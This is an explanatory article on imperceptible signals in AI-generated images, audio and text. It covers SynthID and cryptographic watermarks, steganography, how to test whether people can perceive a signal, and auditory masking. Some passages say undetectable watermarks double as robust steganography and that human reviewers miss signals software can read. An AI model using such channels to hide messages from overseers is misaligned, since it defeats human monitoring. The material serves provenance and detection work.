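# Signals people cannot notice in AI-generated audio, images and text

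## Hidden signals in AI outputs and who can read them

AI-generated audio, images and text can contain information that people do not notice but software can recover. Companies often add it so that anyone who later doubts a file can check where it came from. Someone could also use the same methods to send a hidden message. Most of what researchers know about these signals comes from two older fields, the study of hearing and vision, which measures what people miss, and information hiding, a branch of computer science concerned with what programs can find. Generative AI gives both fields new material because a model makes many random choices while producing an output, and anyone who controls those choices can use them to encode information.

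### A picture with a mark in it

On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and almost at once a fake picture of him in custody began to spread. It shows him flanked by four people in military fatigues, one with "DEA" across the chest, with a white aeroplane behind them. *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* (The Star, 2026) reports that its maker, who posts on X as Ian Weber, told the news agency AFP he had typed a short request into Nano Banana Pro, an image generator within Google's AI assistant Gemini. He cropped out the visible Gemini watermark and posted the picture within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement of the raid. It drew millions of views. Some users asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whether the picture was real, and Grok sometimes answered that it was.

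Cropping had not removed everything. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put copies through Google's reverse image search, some came back with the label "made with Google AI". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, gave uncropped copies to Gemini and got the same verdict; the wording that Euronews (2026) quoted was that "most or all" of the image came from Google AI or had been through it. These tools look for SynthID, a second mark, which Google writes into the pixel values themselves and which two of its executives, Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, describe as "imperceptible signals". (The picture had other faults. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, found odd reflections and textures in it. But the mark does not depend on the generator making mistakes, and generators make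 fewer of them every year.)

A *carrier* is the ordinary sound, image or text that holds a hidden signal, in this case the picture. The *payload* is the information the signal carries, measured in bits. The smallest useful payload confirms a single fact, such as "a Google tool made or edited this", but SynthID can carry more. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's own account of the system, reports that the version offered to partners puts 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. That is enough for more than 10⁴⁰ different labels, so a mark can also identify which model or customer a picture came from.

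The *key* is the secret data that a reader needs to recover the payload, or to reliably detect one. In SynthID the secret is mostly a neural network. Google trains an encoder that writes the mark together with a decoder that reads it. Outsiders can have a picture checked, but they get only the decoder's answer and not the decoder itself. Gowal and colleagues also mention hidden keys that can be used to encode the payload.

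### What an output is, as data

A digital sound is a list of numbers called samples. Each one records the height of the sound wave at one instant, and a compact disc stores 44,100 of them per second for each channel. An image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is usually three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels is therefore a list of 786,432 numbers. Text is a series of characters, each with its own code number, but a language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

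Nobody will see the difference if one colour value in the picture changes from 200 to 201. If each of the 786,432 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3 to the power 786,432 versions of the picture, a number with about 375,000 digits. Some versions would be noticeable (a regular pattern of small steps can show up in a plain sky, for example), but an enormous number would remain even after discarding nearly all of them. A payload can be hidden in the choice of version. Choosing one of *N* versions conveys log₂ *N* bits to anybody who can tell them apart, which is one bit for two versions, two bits for four, and 136 bits for 2¹³⁶.

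Audio can hide a signal in the same way as an image, since a small change to a sample is as hard to hear as a small change to a pixel is to see. In text, the reader can see every letter, but the choice of wording can still carry a signal. For example, the choice between "the meeting starts at nine" and "the meeting begins at nine" can carry one bit. The reader doesn't notice the signal because they see only one of the two sentences and have no reason to wonder about the other.

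Two versions can be "the same to a person" either because people cannot perceive the difference or because they perceive it, or would if they saw both versions together, and do not care. The copies of the Maduro picture that Full Fact collected differed visibly. Some were blurrier, some were tilted, and some had a date in the corner. Full Fact still treated them as one picture, as anyone would.

The room for a hidden signal also varies within a text. After "the capital of France is", a good model has almost no choice of next token, so a watermark can change almost nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* when they tried one cryptographic watermark on text from a DeepSeek model. At reasonable text quality, the model's choices were too predictable for the scheme's own decoder to find the mark.

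Engineers made use of the limits of human sight and hearing long before AI-generated media. *Perceptual coding* is compression that discards or coarsens what a model of human perception predicts people will not notice. A JPEG file commonly stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour, and an MP3 file leaves out sounds that louder ones would cover. Colour television saved bandwidth in a similar way in the 1950s. To hide a signal, an encoder instead adds detail where a compressor could remove it unnoticed. Gowal and colleagues express this as a constraint on training. The encoder may turn an image *x* into a marked image *f(x)* only if the perceptual distance between the two, *d(x, f(x))*, stays at or below a fixed limit ε. Within that limit, training makes the mark as easy to read as it can. A good compressor therefore discards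 detail in the same places where a signal is best hidden.

### Three readers

Whether a hidden signal can be discovered depends on who or what is looking. A person has only eyes or ears and usually one version of the file. Software without the key can read every number in the file exactly and compare statistics over thousands of files. Software with the key can do the same and can also look for the specific signal.

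The oldest way to hide a message in a digital image conceals it from people but usually not from software. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena et al., 2026) describes the method, which replaces the lowest-order bits of the pixel values with bits of the message. For example, the value 200 is 11001000 in binary, and changing the last bit to 1 makes it 11001001, or 201. Viewers can't notice this change, but a program can read the last bits directly. Even if the sender has scrambled the message, statistics tend to reveal that it is there, because an ordinary picture rarely contains equal numbers of 200s and 201s and a long scrambled message evens them out. The more the sender embeds, the larger this statistical change becomes.

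Hiding a signal from software as well as people takes cryptography. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a watermark for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The starting noise is 16,384 numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. The scheme leaves the sizes of these numbers random and uses a pseudorandom code to choose their signs. The key is essentially a list of small groups of positions whose signs fit a rule more often than they would by chance. Without the list, the signs look random, so neither the noise nor the finished picture looks different from the model's usual ones. To detect the watermark, the key holder's program runs the process backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise, then checks the groups.

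They then tested whether software could detect watermarks without the key by training a standard image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures and having it sort new ones. The classifier sorted the new pictures perfectly for every other watermark they tried, but scored 50 percent for theirs, the same as guessing. It had memorised the training pictures without learning anything that applied to new ones. With the key, their detector found the mark in every unedited marked picture when set to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of unmarked ones.

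A signal is *imperceptible* if people do not notice it under stated conditions, whether or not software can detect it. Showing this requires controlled experiments. A signal is *undetectable* if no test of a stated kind, including tests that software runs, can tell the marked item from an ordinary one. For the watermark of Gunn and colleagues, the tests include any program that finishes in a feasible amount of time, even one that can request any number of pictures from the generator.

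That guarantee holds in theory, under cryptographic assumptions and for sufficiently large parameters. The working version uses smaller parameters, and Gunn and colleagues warn against relying on it where undetectability is critical. Work by Wang and colleagues supports that warning. They studied a public-key form of the same code, in which anyone may write a mark but only the holder of a secret key is meant to read it. Under some settings, they could detect the mark with about four million operations, a trivial amount of computing. The classifier's 50 percent therefore shows only that one kind of program failed to find the mark, and a better program may succeed.

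Google does not claim that SynthID is undetectable in this sense, and could not easily do so. SynthID is a *post-hoc* watermark, which the encoder adds to a finished picture, so anybody who has both the unmarked and marked versions can compare them and see that they differ. Gunn and colleagues instead use an *in-generation* watermark, which steers the model's random choices. Google protects SynthID by keeping the unmarked originals and the decoder to itself and by making outside attacks difficult.

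Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that, since 7 October 2026, anyone can submit a picture, video or audio file to Google's SynthID Detector, which recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. People without the key can now get the key holder's reading of a file, but they need to know how to interpret it. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had flagged five images as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians who shared them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Even when a detection is correct, a SynthID mark cannot show whether a Google model invented the whole scene or altered a real photograph.

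### Watermarking and steganography

Watermarking and steganography both hide information in a carrier, but for different purposes. A *watermark* marks where content came from, and its makers want it to survive editing, including deliberate attempts to remove it. *Steganography* hides a message so that nobody suspects there is one. A watermark can work even when people know about it. Google announces that it marks its images, and Weber could have known this when he posted his. Steganography fails as soon as someone suspects there is a message, even if nobody manages to read it.

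Watermarking and steganography overlap so much that a design for one can also be a design for the other. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), a paper on the cryptography behind the watermark of Gunn and colleagues, states that undetectability "is identical to steganographic secrecy", and that an undetectable watermark with a payload of many bits also gives its users robust steganography. Gunn and colleagues had good commercial reasons to want undetectability, since a mark that no efficient program can find cannot have lowered picture quality in any way such a program could measure. But their mark also holds 512 bits that survive a fair amount of editing, or up to 2,500 bits if nobody attacks the picture. At eight bits per character, 2,500 bits is about 310 characters, or two or three sentences. They suggest using it for timestamps, user IDs and digital signatures, but the mathematics allows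 any other content that fits.

People who deal with AI outputs face three practical questions: what human reviewers can catch, what can pass between models, and how long watermarks last once a file circulates. Human reviewers, such as moderators and auditors, have the least information to work with, and more care or time may not help if a signal lies below what eyes and ears can register. A model that takes in another model's output has access to numbers and token choices that a person would never examine, though Grok's answers about the Maduro picture show that a program can process an image and still miss its watermark. Some of the copies that Full Fact checked no longer triggered the SynthID label, possibly because someone had cropped, filtered or screenshotted them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley who had found the watermark himself, told the charity that heavy editing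 can damage or remove it.

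## What it means to prove that people cannot notice a signal

To find out how strong a signal must be before people notice it, experimenters present it at several strengths, many times each and in random order, and count how often observers detect it. The *psychometric function* is the curve that relates detection rate to signal strength. It is usually S-shaped because observers only guess when the signal is very weak, almost never miss it when it is strong, and improve steadily in between. The curve rises gradually because the senses are noisy, so the same person can hear a faint tone on one trial and miss the identical tone on the next.

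### Thresholds

A *threshold* is the strength at which the curve reaches a rate the experimenter chooses. When observers pick between two items, guessing gives 50 percent correct, and experimenters often choose 75 percent. Choosing 90 percent instead would give a higher threshold from the same answers. The *just-noticeable difference* (JND) is the smallest change that observers detect at the chosen rate. For loudness it is about one decibel, an increase of roughly a quarter in the sound's power.

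The JND usually grows with the starting level. Ernst Weber, a German physiologist, found this with lifted weights in the 19th century. Weber's law is ΔI / I = k, where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the JND and k is a constant. If k were 2 percent, a person could just notice 2 grams added to 100 grams, but would need 20 grams added to 1,000 grams to notice a change. The law holds roughly for brightness and loudness, except near the extremes of what people can sense. A hidden signal of fixed size is therefore easier to notice in a quiet passage than in a loud one.

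A signal "below threshold" may still be detectable. In the 1880s the philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested this by having people judge very small differences in weight, in random order and without knowing the right answer. They concluded that accuracy changes continuously with the size of the difference, and that no difference is too small to have some effect on the answers.

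### Sensitivity and caution

If an experimenter asks "did you notice anything?", the answer depends both on how well people can detect the signal and on how willing they are to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each look or listen produces some internal evidence, which varies from moment to moment even when there is no signal. A signal raises the average amount of evidence. The observer says yes when the evidence passes a personal cut-off, called the *criterion*, which a cautious observer sets high.

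The measure of sensitivity is *d′* (d-prime), the distance between the average evidence with and without the signal, in standard deviations. To calculate it, researchers take the hit rate H (how often people say yes when the signal is there) and the false alarm rate F (how often they say yes when it is not):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) flashed an unexpected shape while people were busy with another task. In one experiment, 71 percent of the people shown the shape said they noticed something unusual, as did 7 percent of those shown no shape, which gives a d′ of about 2. In a more cautious group, 50 percent of those shown the shape and 2 percent of those shown no shape might have said yes. That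 group would seem to have missed far more, but its d′ would also be about 2.

A *forced-choice test* mostly avoids the problem. The observer gets two items, one of which contains the signal, and has to pick one even if it feels like a guess. The right choice wins whenever the item with the signal happens to produce more evidence than the other. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because both items contribute noise. Working backwards from the proportion correct gives:

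d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

At 60 percent correct, z is about 0.25 and d′ is about 0.36. At 76 percent correct, d′ is 1, which many laboratories use as the threshold. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, uses it too.

The d′ scale can also be used to estimate how well people detect signals below the threshold. According to *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, d′ rises roughly as the signal's energy to the power 1.4 in human vision, and roughly in proportion to the energy in hearing. If the threshold is set at 76 percent correct, people should still be correct about 61 percent of the time when a visual signal has half the threshold energy.

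The same scale can measure how well programs detect a signal. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) computes d′ for watermark detectors by subtracting the average score of unmarked images from that of marked images, then dividing the difference by the typical spread of the scores.

### Adding up weak evidence

An observer who is right about a single pair only 60 percent of the time can be right almost always by combining many pairs. Suppose the observer gets 100 pairs, knows that the marked item is on the same side in every pair, and has to name the side only once, at the end. An *ideal observer*, a hypothetical one that makes the best possible use of its evidence, would add up the evidence from all 100. If the noise in each pair is independent, the signal's contribution grows 100 times, while the noise partly cancels and grows only 10 times. So d′ rises from 0.36 to 3.6, and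 the final answer is right about 99 percent of the time. An observer who instead made a forced guess on each pair and chose the side guessed most often would be right about 98 percent of the time.

People can add up evidence within a single look, but they do it imperfectly. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* found this ability in monkeys, rats and humans. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, people compared the fluctuating brightness of two disks and were right 72.9 percent of the time after one second, 76.7 percent after two and 79.6 percent after three. Starting from the same one-second score, ideal pooling would have reached about 81 percent after two seconds and 86 percent after three.

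Pooling across files is much harder for a person. It requires knowing that the files share a signal and remembering a hundred impressions too faint to put into words. In ordinary viewing, someone who decides a picture looks fine moves on and retains no impression to combine with the next one. People also do especially badly with weak signals. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* calculates that at a d′ of 1 a human observer can be at most about 33 percent efficient in hearing and 24 percent in vision, so people need at least about three times as much signal energy as an ideal observer in hearing and four times as much in vision.

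Software does not have these difficulties, and it can pool evidence within a single file as well as across many. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a lamp that marks any video filmed under it. The lamp can switch between two nearly identical whites up to 15 times a second, and the pattern of switching encodes the payload. Each switch changes a pixel by about one step out of 256, which camera noise can easily hide. The decoding program averages the whole frame, about a million pixels, which cancels most of the noise. It read 6,400 bits from each of three cameras without an error.

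Pooling examples works only if they share a pattern that the program can align. If a signal's d′ is exactly zero for a given test, it stays at zero however many examples are pooled.

### Proof by identity

Claims that people cannot notice a signal rest on three kinds of proof, which differ greatly in strength: identity, prediction from a model of perception, and experiments that found no evidence that people noticed the signal.

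The strongest proof that people cannotnotice a signal is that what they see or hear is identical with and without it. For example, two image files can differ in a comment stored in the file header and still produce exactly the same light on the screen. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at the picture, so no experiment is needed.

The argument also applies when the light differs but the eye's receptors respond in the same way. Colour vision depends on three kinds of cone cell, and two lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response in all three. Vision scientists call such a pair *metamers*. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, explain that no amount of skill could tell them apart, because later stages of vision cannot recover information that an early stage has discarded. The same is true of hearing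 and the other senses.

The match has to be exact, however, and cones vary somewhat from person to person. The two whites that Kawachi and colleagues used were only close to a match. They asked 15 people, five times with each light, whether they had noticed any flicker. People reported flicker on 7 of the 75 trials with the switching light and 2 of the 75 with a steady one, and the team called the signal "effectively imperceptible" for most observers. Those counts give a d′ of about 0.6, equivalent to getting about two out of three right in a forced-choice test. With so few reports, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the experiment cannot rule out a real difference, and neither can the argument that the two whites affect the cones identically, because the match was not exact.

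### Proof by prediction

Most signals change what reaches the sensory receptors, so the usual argument is that a model of human perception predicts the change will go unnoticed. Gowal and colleagues make this kind of claim when they set a limit ε on the perceptual distance between an original and its marked copy, though they also ran studies with human raters. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, and it applies only under the conditions for which the model was built.

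The lamp experiment shows how a model can fail outside the conditions it describes. Colour scientists measure the difference between two colours with a formula called ΔE, and untrained people generally cannot see a difference of 2 or less when the colours are side by side. For comparison, Kawachi and colleagues tested an ordinary white light that repeatedly dimmed by 3 percent and recovered. The ΔE between the full and dimmed light was 0.61, far below the limit, yet people reported flicker on 74 of 75 trials. The limit applies to steady colours, and the eye is much more sensitive to the same difference when the colours alternate.

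Models of spatial vision have a similar problem. Eyesight gets coarser away from the centre of gaze, so these models average the features of an image over windows that grow with distance from that centre. If an experimenter scrambles a picture but keeps all the averages the same, the model predicts that nobody will see a difference. Earlier work had found that people could not tell such pictures apart when each window was about half as wide as its distance from the centre of gaze. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) retested this in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* and found that what the picture shows matters more than this rule about window size. Broderick and colleagues similarly found that, with large windows, scrambling was obvious in a picture of a city skyline but hard to spot in a picture of a llama, much of which looks like cloud.

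Some watermarking papers measure only pixel error, which is hardly a model of perception. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) fixes every watermark at a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 42 decibels, a typical change of about 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Changing every pixel by 2 steps gives that figure, and so does changing only one pixel in a hundred by 20 steps, although the second could put a visible blotch in a clear sky. The paper explains that equal signal power allows a fair comparison of how well software can detect different marks, but a PSNR of 42 decibels is not evidence about what people see. Large pixel errors can also go unnoticed. The scrambled pictures of Broderick and colleagues were very different from the originals pixel by pixel, yet viewers looking at the centre could not tell the subtler ones from the originals.

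### Proof by failing to find detection

The remaining option is to test people and find that they do no better than guessing. This is the most direct evidence because it involves real people and the real signal, but it is easy to overrate. If observers get 50 out of 100 forced choices right, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 40 to 60 percent. Their true rate could therefore be near 60 percent, and an ideal observer with that rate on single examples would be right 99 percent of the time when pooling 100 examples.

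More trials narrow the interval, but they still cannot rule out a signal that an ideal observer could detect with enough examples. If people scored exactly 50 percent over ten thousand trials, the result would rule out accuracy much above 51 percent. An ideal observer who was 51 percent accurate on a single example could reach 99 percent by combining ten thousand of them. In general, when an experiment of *n* trials comes out at chance, it cannot rule out a signal that an ideal observer could detect almost perfectly from *n* examples.

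Many engineers believed that compact disc quality already captures everything people can hear, and one well-known experiment seemed to support this. Listeners comparing high-resolution recordings with CD-quality versions got 276 of 554 trials right, or 49.8 percent. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined that experiment with 17 others and found 6,736 correct answers out of 12,645, or 53.3 percent. Guessing would do that well about once in ten trillion attempts. The first experiment's result is consistent with this, because its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly 46 to 54 percent, includes 53.3.

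(Pooling studies does not remove their flaws. Reiss found few small published studies with null results, which can be a sign that others went unpublished, although much of this pattern disappeared once he separated studies with trained and untrained listeners. On the other hand, some of the "high-resolution" recordings in the famous experiment may not have contained any extra detail to hear.)

Tests of individual people are weaker still. With ten trials, a listener must get 9 or 10 right for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A listener who would answer correctly 60 percent of the time in the long run would score that high less than one time in twenty, so a group of such listeners could easily all fail to reach significance.

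Psychologists have the same problem when they try to show that people are unaware of something. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviews experiments in which people find a target faster in layouts that repeat, apparently without noticing the repetition. *Regressive research* reports that the review pooled 67 experiments, none of which had found significant awareness, and that the combined results showed some. The average test had about a one in five chance of detecting awareness that was really there.

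A group average can also hide the few people who notice a signal. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, simulated groups in which a quarter of the people were aware, with a true rate of about 56 percent, and the rest only guessed. The group average was 51.6 percent, which is easy to mistake for chance. They recommend comparing both the scores and their spread with what guessing alone would produce, because a few skilled people, or a mixture of high and low scorers, will widen the spread. They applied their tests to 79 published results and found some cases of awareness that the standard tests had missed.

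A study that fails to find detection is most useful when it also reports which detection rates its results rule out. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* reports that people identified hidden faces 50.17 percent of the time, with an interval of 47.65 to 52.70. This makes a group rate of 60 percent very unlikely, but not a rate of 52 percent. Researchers can also decide in advance how large a rate would matter, then test whether the true rate is below it.

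### Who was looking, and how

A claim that people cannot notice a signal applies only to the people and conditions tested. In the audio studies, training made the largest difference. Untrained listeners showed only a small effect, but those who had learned what to listen for and had heard examples were correct about 60 percent of the time, according to a statement from Reiss's university department, the Centre for Digital Music (2016). Time may matter too. Studies with samples or gaps of 30 seconds or more averaged 57 percent correct, against 52 percent for shorter ones, but many of the longer studies also trained their listeners, so the effects of time and training are hard to separate.

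None of the 18 experiments used headphones, so they don't show what headphone listeners would hear. Headphones could make a signal easier or harder to notice. They block room noise, but in standard hearing tests people often need a tone to be 6 to 10 decibels stronger through headphones than from a loudspeaker, partly because covering the ear makes the body's own noises louder.

With pictures, what people notice depends on where they look and how closely. Broderick and colleagues showed each image for a fifth of a second to people who were looking at its centre. Under those conditions, people did not notice the scrambling in some of the pictures, but anyone who looks directly at the edges of those pictures can see it. A reviewer who can zoom in and spend a minute on each picture is doing a different task from the people in that experiment.

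The surroundings can change during an experiment even when nobody intends to test their effect. In *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising* (2026), volunteers judged whether pairs of images were equally noisy. The just-noticeable difference (JND) for noisy images was lower in the second of four blocks, and the experimenters switched to a lighter background after that block. The background, practice or the images themselves may have contributed to the difference.

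People are also more likely to notice a signal if they are told where to look. Someone who doesn't know where a mark might be has to watch many places at once, and random variation in any of them can look like the mark. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* found that uncertainty about position helps explain how well people detect patterns in natural images, even after thousands of trials. So if a company tests its watermark on people who don't know what it looks like, the result may not hold for someone who has read a post explaining how to spot it.

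### One item or two

An observer who has the original can look for any difference from it, while an observer with only one item has to decide whether that item looks wrong. This is harder, partly because one item gives one sample of evidence instead of two. If the observer favors neither yes nor no, and the two answers are equally likely to be right, the proportion correct is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. In a two-item test it is Φ(d′/√2). When d′ is 1, the observer is right 69 percent of the time with one item and 76 percent with two.

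The other reason, which usually matters more, is that pictures naturally vary a great deal. A slight green tint is easy to see next to the untinted original, but by itself it could come from the lighting, the camera or somebody's taste. For anyone without the original, this variation acts as extra noise and lowers d′ itself.

The result also depends on which two items people compare, because two altered files can look alike even when both look different from the original. In one of the models that Broderick and colleagues tested, people could tell a scrambled picture from the original once the size setting of the averaging windows passed 0.065. They could tell two scrambled pictures apart only once the setting passed 0.252, almost four times as large.

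If people cannot tell marked copies from their originals in a good side-by-side test, that is stronger evidence that they cannot notice the watermark than if they cannot pick out marked files one at a time. Switching between the two versions in the same place on the screen may be stricter still, given how easily people saw the dimming lamp. A single-item result still matters for moderators, who rarely have the original, but it does not apply to someone who has both files, such as a photographer whose picture somebody else edited.

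### Perceiving without noticing

People can also fail to report a signal that their senses have registered. In their first experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked people to judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to one side at the same time. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6 percent said no. Those people then had to say whether the line had been on the left or the right, and 63.6 percent answered correctly, a d′ of 0.51. People who were confident that they had seen nothing unusual also did better than chance.

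Each person saw only one unexpected line, so the result describes only the group. Everybody may have picked up a little, or some may have seen the line fairly well and been reluctant to say so. In either case, "no, I didn't notice anything" is weak evidence that people cannot perceive a signal. Somebody who expects the signal, or has a reason to look for it, may well find it. Whether unnoticed signals can influence people's decisions is a separate question, and *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* found no sign that they do in eight studies.

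People can take a long time to find something in plain view, even when they are searching for it. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page of letters, where a single Q among many Os stands out at once, but finding a single O among Qs means checking the letters one by one. If the letters are bold, the O becomes much easier to find.

A person can notice something without understanding that it is a signal. Readers can see whether a sentence says that a meeting "starts" or "begins" at nine, but better eyesight would not tell them that the choice of word carried one bit of information.

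## Sounds hidden by other sounds

An MP3 encoder relies on a model that predicts what people will not hear. Engineers have refined such models since the 1980s, and much of the world has listened to the results, so hearing is a good place to check how accurate such predictions are. Designers of audio watermarks use the same models, or simplified parts of them, to choose where to hide a signal.

### How quiet and how high

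Engineers measure sound levels in decibels. Each increase of 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in power. In a silent room, a young person can just hear a 1 kHz tone (1,000 vibrations a second) at about 0 decibels. Conversation reaches about 60.

The threshold in quiet depends heavily on frequency. A formula that the German acoustician Ernst Terhardt fitted to measurements gives it in decibels for a tone of *f* kHz:

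T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula gives a threshold of 23 decibels at 100 Hz, 3 at 1 kHz and −5 at 3.3 kHz, where the ear canal resonates and hearing is most sensitive. At higher frequencies the last term dominates, and the threshold rises to about 11 decibels at 10 kHz and 66 at 16 kHz. A typical listener therefore notices a 16 kHz tone only if it is stronger than ordinary conversation.

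Textbooks give the range of human hearing as 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but the upper limit falls with age because the cells that respond to the highest frequencies wear out first. Many people in their fifties hear little above 12 or 13 kHz. Some British shopkeepers have used a device called the Mosquito, which emits a tone of about 17 kHz, to drive away teenagers without bothering older customers. A watermark at 17 kHz could likewise go unnoticed in a listening test with middle-aged volunteers but annoy younger listeners.

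A sound too high for anyone to hear would go unnoticed, but many systems would lose it. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second contains nothing above 8 kHz. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that works around this limit. The caller's phone plays tones between 20 and 21.5 kHz and records their reflections from the moving mouth, which helps to show that a live person is speaking. The call can't carry the ultrasound, so the app uses the reflections to shape a watermark and adds it to the audible speech, where other sound has to hide it.

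### Masking

A louder sound raises the threshold for hearing a quieter one. Suppose a dripping tap is just audible at 10 decibels in a silent kitchen, but must reach 30 decibels to be heard when the extractor fan is on. The tap's *masked threshold* is then 30 decibels, and the fan provides 20 decibels of masking.

Much of this masking happens in the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear. A membrane inside it vibrates near the entrance for high frequencies and near the far end for low ones, so it acts like a row of overlapping filters. Two sounds that fall into the same filter vibrate the same part of the membrane, and the ear has trouble separating them. Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Labs, estimated the width of the filters around 1940 by playing a tone in the middle of a band of noise and widening the band. The tone became harder to hear until the band reached a certain width,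 after which widening it further made no difference.

That width is the *critical band*. A standard formula, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use in the audio watermark *XAttnMark*, gives it in hertz for a centre frequency of *f* kHz:

W(f) = 25 + 75 (1 + 1.4 f²)^0.69

The bands are about 100 Hz wide at the bottom of the range, 160 Hz at 1 kHz and 2,300 Hz at 10 kHz. Engineers divide the audible range into about 25 of them. The ninth runs from 920 to 1,080 Hz.

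Masking also spreads into neighbouring bands, much further towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones. Vibrations enter the cochlea at the high-frequency end, so a low sound passes through and disturbs the places that respond to higher sounds, while a high sound dies out before it reaches the low-frequency end. In an approximation common in audio coding, a masker of 70 decibels at 1 kHz acts like one of about 49 decibels three bands higher, around 1.6 kHz, and like one of about 19 decibels three bands lower, around 570 Hz.

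A loud sound can also hide quieter ones that come before or after it. It masks later sounds for 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the effect fades as the ear recovers. It masks earlier sounds only if they come within about 20 milliseconds before it. The usual explanation for this backward effect is that a faint sound takes longer to process than a loud one, so the loud one catches up. The backward effect is much weaker in highly practiced listeners.

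### Why noise hides a tone better than a tone hides noise

In 1988 James Johnston, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much weaker a sound must be for another sound in the same critical band to hide it. Noise must be 14.5 + *i* decibels weaker than a tone that hides it, where *i* is the band number, while a tone only has to be 5.5 decibels weaker than noise that hides it.

A 70-decibel tone at 1 kHz is in band 9, so the margin is 14.5 + 9 = 23.5 decibels, and the tone hides noise up to 46.5 decibels. Noise at the same level in the same band hides a tone up to 64.5 decibels. The 18-decibel difference is a factor of about 60 in power.

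Noise hides a tone better than a tone hides noise because a pure tone is perfectly steady and random noise isn't. Adding noise at 46.5 decibels to a 70-decibel tone raises the power by less than half a percent, far too little to hear as extra loudness. But it also makes the tone's level waver, typically by around 0.4 decibels either way, and people are good at hearing a steady sound become rough. The level of noise already wavers, so a faint tone added to it has to make the whole band noticeably stronger to be heard. A tone 5.5 decibels below the noise adds 28 percent to the power, or 1.1 decibels, which is close to the smallest change in loudness people can notice.

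Both margins are averages, and individual listeners can differ from them by several decibels. The margins also describe two pure cases, and real music lies somewhere between them, so a coder has to estimate where.

### Inside a perceptual coder

A perceptual coder cuts the recording into short overlapping blocks and splits each block into several hundred narrow frequency components. To estimate the masked threshold for a block, it adds up the power in each critical band and spreads some of it into the neighbouring bands, mostly the higher ones. It then subtracts a margin that lies between Johnston's two figures, depending on whether the power is concentrated in a few peaks, like a tone, or distributed evenly, like noise. If the result is lower than the threshold in quiet, the coder uses the threshold in quiet instead.

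The last step is to allocate bits. The coder stores each component as a rounded number, and the rounding error comes out of the loudspeaker as noise. Each extra bit halves the rounding steps and lowers this noise by about 6 decibels. If band 9 contains a 70-decibel tone, the rounding noise has to be at least 23.5 decibels weaker, which takes about four bits per component. If the band contains noise instead of a tone, the rounding noise only has to be 5.5 decibels weaker, and one bit is nearly enough. A component below the masked threshold gets no bits, whereas a compact disc uses 16 bits for every sample.

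If the file has to be very small, there may be too few bits to keep the noise below the threshold everywhere, and then people can hear it. *Efficient Audio Enhancement with a Differentiable Psychoacoustic Loss* (Abreu, Miranda and Biscainho, 2026) describes a neural network trained to repair such files. At 32 kilobits per second, the MP3 encoder used in the study removed everything above about 11 kHz. In training, the network was penalised for differences from the original sound that a model of masking predicted people would hear. Listeners rated its results 52 percent higher than those of a version that was also penalised for differences in the raw spectrum, which suggests that the masking model captures something about hearing that raw differences don't.

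Audio encoders can also add pre-echo, a faint smear of noise before a sharp sound. A common design processes 2,048 samples at once, or 46 milliseconds at the CD sampling rate, and the rounding noise spreads over the whole block. If a castanet clicks near the end of the block, the noise begins 40 milliseconds earlier, but the click can hide only about the last 20, so listeners hear the rest. Encoders reduce pre-echo by switching to blocks of about 6 milliseconds when they detect a sudden sound.

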